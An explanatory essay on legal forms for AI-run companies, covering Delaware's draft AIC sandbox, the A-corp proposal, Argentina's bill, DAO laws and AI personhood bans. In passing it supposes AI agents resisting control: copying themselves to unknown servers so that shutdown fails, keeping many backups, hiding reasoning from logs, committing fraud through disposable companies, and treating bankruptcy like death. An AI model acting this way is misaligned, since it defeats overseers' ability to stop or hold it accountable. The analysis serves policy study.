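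Bayern argues that AI-run companies would add little danger, because software can already do nearly everything they could do with the help of one willing human. An owner could approve every decision her AI made without reading it. LoPucki replies that almost any human would refuse to go along at some point, that the state can threaten her, and that she cannot be copied. These points hold for an owner who pays attention, but less so for one who never reviews the AI's decisions. Some of the danger will therefore arise whether or not any state recognizes a company without humans. If the company has a human owner, though, the state would at least know whom to prosecute for this neglect.

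### Software that does not need a charter

All of these threats work only if the software needs something that only a legal company can have. LoPucki gives the example of a ransomware program, which encrypts people's files and demands payment to unlock them. The program could collect the ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it could not lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it. It could pretend to be a human, but that would be a crime, and sooner or later someone would expect to meet that person. A company gives the program a lawful identity and lets it send a different employee to each meeting.

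A system that plans to stay in business for years has good reason to protect its company's identity, but a fraudulent one may need a company without caring which. *Human Indignity* (2018), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes a hypothetical "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to carry out some goal, legal or not, and that then ceases to exist, leaving nobody responsible. Threatening to dissolve this extreme form of phoenix company would be pointless, since it already plans to dissolve. A state could do more by making each new company slower and more expensive to obtain, for example by checking a human's identity or requiring a deposit, though this would burden honest founders too.

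Some software might operate without a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep going out. The state would have no charter to revoke and nobody to tax, so the newsletter could undercut competitors that paid their taxes. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that people might arrange this on purpose, by giving an AI its instructions and then renouncing ownership.

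Courts have already dealt with an organization that had no charter. In the Ooki DAO case, a judge treated the token holders as an association that a regulator could sue, but that approach only works if the organization has members. For software without members, Fagan proposes using property law. If the program runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that user should normally own it and owe any tax on it. If it runs on a large cloud service, he would usually give it to the first party to decrypt it and take control. If the software is harmful or not worth the effort of capturing, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

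Bounties would give the state many more investigators than it could employ, without requiring it to know where the software came from. They would work best on a program that exists in one place. If a program had a hundred backups, capturing one copy would not stop it, so the government would have to pay only for shutting down every copy and find a way to confirm that none remained. It would also have to make sure that nobody was releasing ownerless programs to collect the bounties on them.

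## Legal forms proposed for AI-run companies

Founders can already try to use ordinary LLCs to put software in charge of a company, as Bayern showed, without telling the state. In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed legal forms that would let such companies operate openly. The Delaware proposal, the more cautious of the two, would revive several controls that states dropped long ago for ordinary companies, including case-by-case approval and a binding statement of purpose.

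### Entering Delaware's sandbox

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. No one had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

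AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which a state relaxes some rules so that companies can test a product under supervision. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it.

Delaware will form an ordinary company within an hour, but an AIC would need approval from a committee with ten voting members, which would normally have 30 days to decide. The secretary of state would chair the committee, and the other voting members would include the attorney general, the state's chief justice and two people with experience in AI. Applicants would have to explain how their idea would benefit the public and what risks it poses to people who never deal with the company, much as the promoters of a bridge or a bank once had to persuade a legislature. Each new idea would need its own application.

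An applicant could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal law and consumer protection law would still apply, and people could still sue for damages.

The applicant must also swear that it can terminate the agent, and describe how it would stop unauthorized activity in an emergency. The committee can demand a demonstration, which would be stronger evidence than an oath, but it does not have to. If the agent had copied itself to a server the applicant did not know about, the oath would be false, and people might not find out until they tried to switch the agent off.

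Read literally, the draft would also bar AICs from selling to consumers. An AIC may test its idea only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals are not entities. A shop like Andon Market could buy from wholesalers but not sell to shoppers. The drafters may not have intended this, since they preserved consumer protection law.

### Who owns an AIC

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, whose name appears in a public filing. An AIC could not own another AIC. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve immediately, with no grace period to find a new one. These rules would block Bayern's first method, in which the founder resigns, and would stop two AICs from owning each other.

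Only a Delaware entity could apply to the sandbox, but nothing in the draft requires a human to own or control that entity. Two ordinary LLCs could own each other, as in Bayern's second method, and one of them could apply to form an AIC. The committee might well notice, because the application has to name a human contact and disclose the legal history of key personnel. But the contact would have no duty to supervise the agent, so a nominee could fill that role. Hoel and Aguirre want a human with real control over the company, which is a much stronger requirement than a named contact.

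### Records and intent

The AI agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The member would have to keep the test's business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for two years after the test ended and show them to the state on request. A company that deleted its logs before an investigation would therefore be breaking the law. The rule might not cover reasoning in neuralese, which may never leave the model as output.

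Because software may have no provable state of mind, the draft would also have courts presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Courts would also presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent held or could work out from its training.

Suppose an AIC sold a warehouse and gave the buyer false figures for the building's running costs. A buyer who sues for fraud normally has to prove that the seller knew the truth. If the correct figures were in the agent's files, the AIC would have to show that the agent did not know them.

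These presumptions would help mainly in civil cases, because the US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell a criminal jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

### When the member pays

An AIC would need money of its own. Let M be a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, A the company's total assets, L its liabilities, including possible ones such as a pending lawsuit, and C its cash and near-cash. The company must keep

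A > L + M and C ≥ M

If M is $1 million and the AIC owes $3 million, it needs more than $4 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. It may not pay its member anything that would take it below these limits.

The member's protection depends on this capital. A victim could try to make the member pay just by showing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, but only if the AIC had too little capital when it caused the harm. Regardless of capital, the member is liable if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. A violation counts as wilful even if the member did not recognize that the conduct was illegal but should have.

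This reverses the usual priorities in veil piercing, where courts often look at formalities and seldom act on thin capital alone. Under the draft, a lack of capital would remove an important part of the member's protection, and skipping formalities would not by itself make the member liable. Carlton, the taxi owner, would probably have had to put in more money or risk paying Walkovszky himself.

The draft does not make clear whether the member must pay when an accident costs more than the company has. Suppose an AIC with $5 million in assets and no debts causes $50 million of damage. The member appears not to be liable, because the AIC had enough capital when it acted. But the member must also contribute whatever the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. If M is $1 million, an AIC that owes $50 million needs more than $51 million in assets, so the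 member would have to add more than $46 million.

On that reading, the member would have almost no limited liability. A court would probably reject it, because it would make the protection pointless. If so, Shavell's judgment-proof problem would remain for any accident that caused more harm than the AIC's assets could cover, and much would depend on how high the secretary of state set M. The legislature ought to settle the question before anyone forms an AIC.

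A duty to contribute is also worth little if the member is an LLC with no money. The applicant must prove adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

### A purpose that matters again

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Its certificate would have to describe the business in reasonable detail, and the AIC could act only within that description. If an AIC formed to manage warehouse stock began trading cryptocurrency, its member could become liable for the losses, and the state would have grounds to dissolve the AIC.

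The draft also presumes that outsiders know what is in an AIC's public filings. The same presumption left the coke merchant in *Re Jon Beauforte* unpaid. The draft does not make unauthorized contracts void, but an AIC could try to escape one by arguing that its supplier should have known it had no power to sign.

The member could rewrite the purpose at any time by filing an amendment, without anyone's approval. A member planning to trade cryptocurrency could amend the purpose first and avoid liability for acting outside the old one. Amending would help less inside the sandbox, because the state could also close an AIC whose business went beyond the application the committee approved. If Delaware later made AICs permanent and abolished the committee, the purpose statement would give the public no more protection than an ordinary company's does.

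### How Delaware could end an AIC

The sandbox administrator, who is the secretary of state or someone she chooses, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law or was about to, had gone beyond its purpose or approved application, or was harming Delaware or its residents. This power covers harm that no law forbids, as winding up in the public interest does in Britain, but unlike the British power it does not require a judge. An AIC could lose its permission to operate in a day, whereas Delaware's suit against Backpage took months.

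The Court of Chancery could also dissolve an AIC that lacked capital, acted outside its purpose, broke the law or had gone 30 days without an AI agent. The attorney general, the secretary of state or any creditor could apply for the order. Unlike the Unocal coalition, an unpaid supplier would not have to persuade an attorney general to act.

The administrator can act quickly partly because so few people could review its decisions. A participant could appeal only to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs, and the draft bars any further appeal. State law cannot prevent a company from bringing a federal constitutional claim, but that remedy is narrow and expensive. The lack of review is easier to defend here than it was for the June order against Anthropic, because participants would have accepted the terms in advance in exchange for a temporary privilege.

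The administrator might also fail to act, because Delaware's secretary of state has publicly promoted AICs and closing one could hurt the programme's reputation. A creditor could still go to the Court of Chancery, but a neighbour with no claim for money could only complain to officials.

A dissolved AIC could keep trading for a "reasonable time" if that would increase the value of its assets. The member would normally wind up the business, although the court could appoint a receiver instead. The AIC could also sell its property, which might include the agent, as Character.AI's models were for sale in its bankruptcy. The draft would not prevent a former member from immediately putting the same agent in charge of an ordinary LLC.

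The legislature would also keep the usual reserved power, which here lets it change or repeal the law for every existing AIC.

### The case for a trial

In July, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, made the case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026). Both have a stake in the framework's success, because Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing it with industry. They argue that a US ban on AI-run companies would fail because the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say an AIC would at least give victims a known defendant, and the trial would let officials watch how such companies behave before deciding on permanent rules.

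The last argument is the strongest, since there is little evidence about how AI-run companies behave over long periods. But the public might not learn much from the trial. Quinn points out that records participants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share them with other agencies and grand juries, and the committee would have to publish a final report, but a business deciding whether to trade with an AIC could not ask the state to see earlier complaints against it.

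The offshore argument is weaker because the sandbox is voluntary. A founder who wants to avoid courts has no reason to apply for permission, submit to audits and let an official close her company without a hearing. She could form an ordinary LLC, which the draft would not affect. Delaware would probably attract the founders who least need supervision, unless it also required existing AI-run companies to register.

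On 26 October, Representative James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware Governor Matt Meyer for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. They would eventually make registration compulsory. Any change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

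When a human forms an A-corp, one AI agent receives a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves a message is genuine. The agent can use the key to issue tokens that give other agents limited authority. If the A-corp acts as a personal assistant, for example, this agent might start seventeen copies of itself, let one read network settings and let another spend up to $100. Before accepting an order from the copy that can spend money, a seller would check its token against a public registry, which would take a fraction of a second.

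The law would treat every action taken with a valid token as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a disobedient copy. A court would not have to decide whether the seventeen copies were one agent or many.

The proposal relies on the A-corp's assets to discipline the agents inside it. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and an agent would hold both through its A-corp, so a damages award would take away resources the agents need. The agent with the main key would have good reason to share broad authority only with agents that want the same things, and to monitor the rest. A-corps that gave authority to the wrong agents would waste their assets and fail, so the survivors would tend to have consistent goals.

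An A-corp with consistent goals may still break the law. Competition rewards A-corps that gain and keep assets. If the state catches only one fraud in twenty, an A-corp that is good at fraud may grow faster than an honest competitor. An A-corp with few assets also has little to lose, like the chemical company in Shavell's model.

The human owner could make this worse by taking the profits out. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges the possibility and suggests that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay the agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. But many owners would hesitate to fund goals they did not choose.

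If an A-corp harmed someone, the company would pay first. Its owners would normally lose only their investment, but courts could pierce the corporate veil if the owners had underfunded the company, and owners would remain liable for their own wrongdoing. The proposal allows for unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need a stronger incentive. The state could also confiscate an A-corp's assets or dissolve it.

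Compulsory registration would cover the companies that Delaware's sandbox would miss. AI agents would need an A-corp to take economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check their credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. These checks would be expensive for small businesses, so a government could begin with finance, health care and other risky industries. Sellers abroad could still deal with unregistered agents unless their own governments adopted similar rules.

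*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would record each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organization, rather than as the manager of a company. According to the paper, current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. Treating the agent as registered property would keep that responsibility with whoever deployed it, but would give up the A-corp's main attraction, which is that the agent itself has something to lose.

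### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law it has used since 1972. The bill would let AI agents run companies with no human shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The law firm Marval explains in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* that companies operating through AI would not need staff but would have to include "Automated" in their names. In early July it was unclear whether Congress would pass the bill.

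Even the most independent type of company in the bill, modelled on a DAO, would need humans in some roles. A legal representative would sign documents that require a person's signature. A founder, called the promoter, would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company would also need a human compliance officer. Lawyers who have analysed the draft think a director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what it does.

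The promoter and the representative might not be much help to someone the company injures years later. The promoter's liability seems to concern the company's beginnings, and the representative may only have signed papers. The victim would then have to rely on the company's assets or find a director who had supervised the AI.

Other Argentine texts divide responsibility in similar ways. Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO* discusses a bill on digital organizations that would make an administrator responsible for harm caused by his own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of his powers or breaches of the law. A bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would offer registration within 24 hours and cover automated companies, but it would also provide for identifying a company's real owners.

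The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticized the government's plan because nobody can send an AI to prison. President Javier Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, people have even more reason to want a legal entity whose assets they can claim. He also thought Harari contradicted himself by warning that AI would be reckless while arguing that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei expects AI-run companies to take fewer risks than human ones.

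Milei's first point is correct only if the company has assets, and he does not mention a minimum. His second point is a fair reply to Harari, but it assumes that the AI needs its company to survive, which would not be true of a "suicidal corporation". Milei also pointed out that the law could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets, as it can with any other company. Argentina would then have its ordinary powers over companies, but nothing like the Delaware administrator's power to act immediately.

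### Laws for DAOs

Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021, and Tennessee and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022. These laws mainly protect a DAO's token holders from the kind of personal liability that threatened Ooki DAO's members. Legislators wrote them for groups that vote through software, before AI agents could run a business. *How to Count AIs* still treats the Wyoming and Tennessee laws as a precedent, because they let software do some of the work of human managers in a legally recognized organization.

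A Wyoming DAO is a type of LLC. If it harms someone, it pays from whatever it owns, and its members ordinarily lose only what they put in. Wyoming requires no minimum capital. The secretary of state can order a DAO dissolved if it no longer has a lawful purpose, and a DAO also dissolves if it takes no action for a year. An AI agent could easily avoid the inactivity rule by approving something trivial every few months.

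The Marshall Islands also registers DAOs as LLCs, whether or not they seek a profit, and shields their members in a similar way. A DAO needs a local representative there but can do all its business elsewhere. An American or European court could hold the DAO liable and seize property within the court's reach, but only the Marshall Islands, which earns fees from registering DAOs, could dissolve the organization.

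### Bans on AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI.

These laws would bar courts from letting an AI model own a house in its own name, but they probably would not stop a model from running an LLC. North Dakota's definition of a person, for example, still includes organizations. Delaware's draft might cause a dispute because it counts an AI agent as a "person" when the agent acts as an AIC's manager. A Utah official could cite that clause to justify not recognizing an AIC. The AIC could answer that it is a separate entity and that nobody has asked Utah to recognize the agent.

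A more direct approach is Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, which proposed to prohibit AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. That would rule out an openly AI-run company under Ohio law. A human could still hold the title and approve whatever the AI recommended, but the state could then hold that person responsible. The internal affairs doctrine would make it hard to apply the ban to a company chartered in Delaware, unless Ohio made compliance a condition of doing business in the state.

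### California's AB 316

California lets companies use AI but limits the defences they can raise when sued over harm it allegedly caused. Under AB 316, defendants cannot argue that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 could matter even if the AI was running a company with limited liability. Delaware's draft protects an AIC's member from the company's debts, but not from liability for the member's own conduct. Suppose a member modified its agent to ignore safety warnings, and the agent then ordered a shipment that injured a worker in California. The worker could sue the member for negligence, and AB 316 would bar the member from arguing that the agent had made the decision by itself.

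The worker would still have to prove that the member was careless, because AB 316 removes a defence but does not make anyone automatically liable for what an AI does. If the member had bought a well-tested agent, supervised it properly and given the AIC enough capital, the worker might have a claim only against the AIC.
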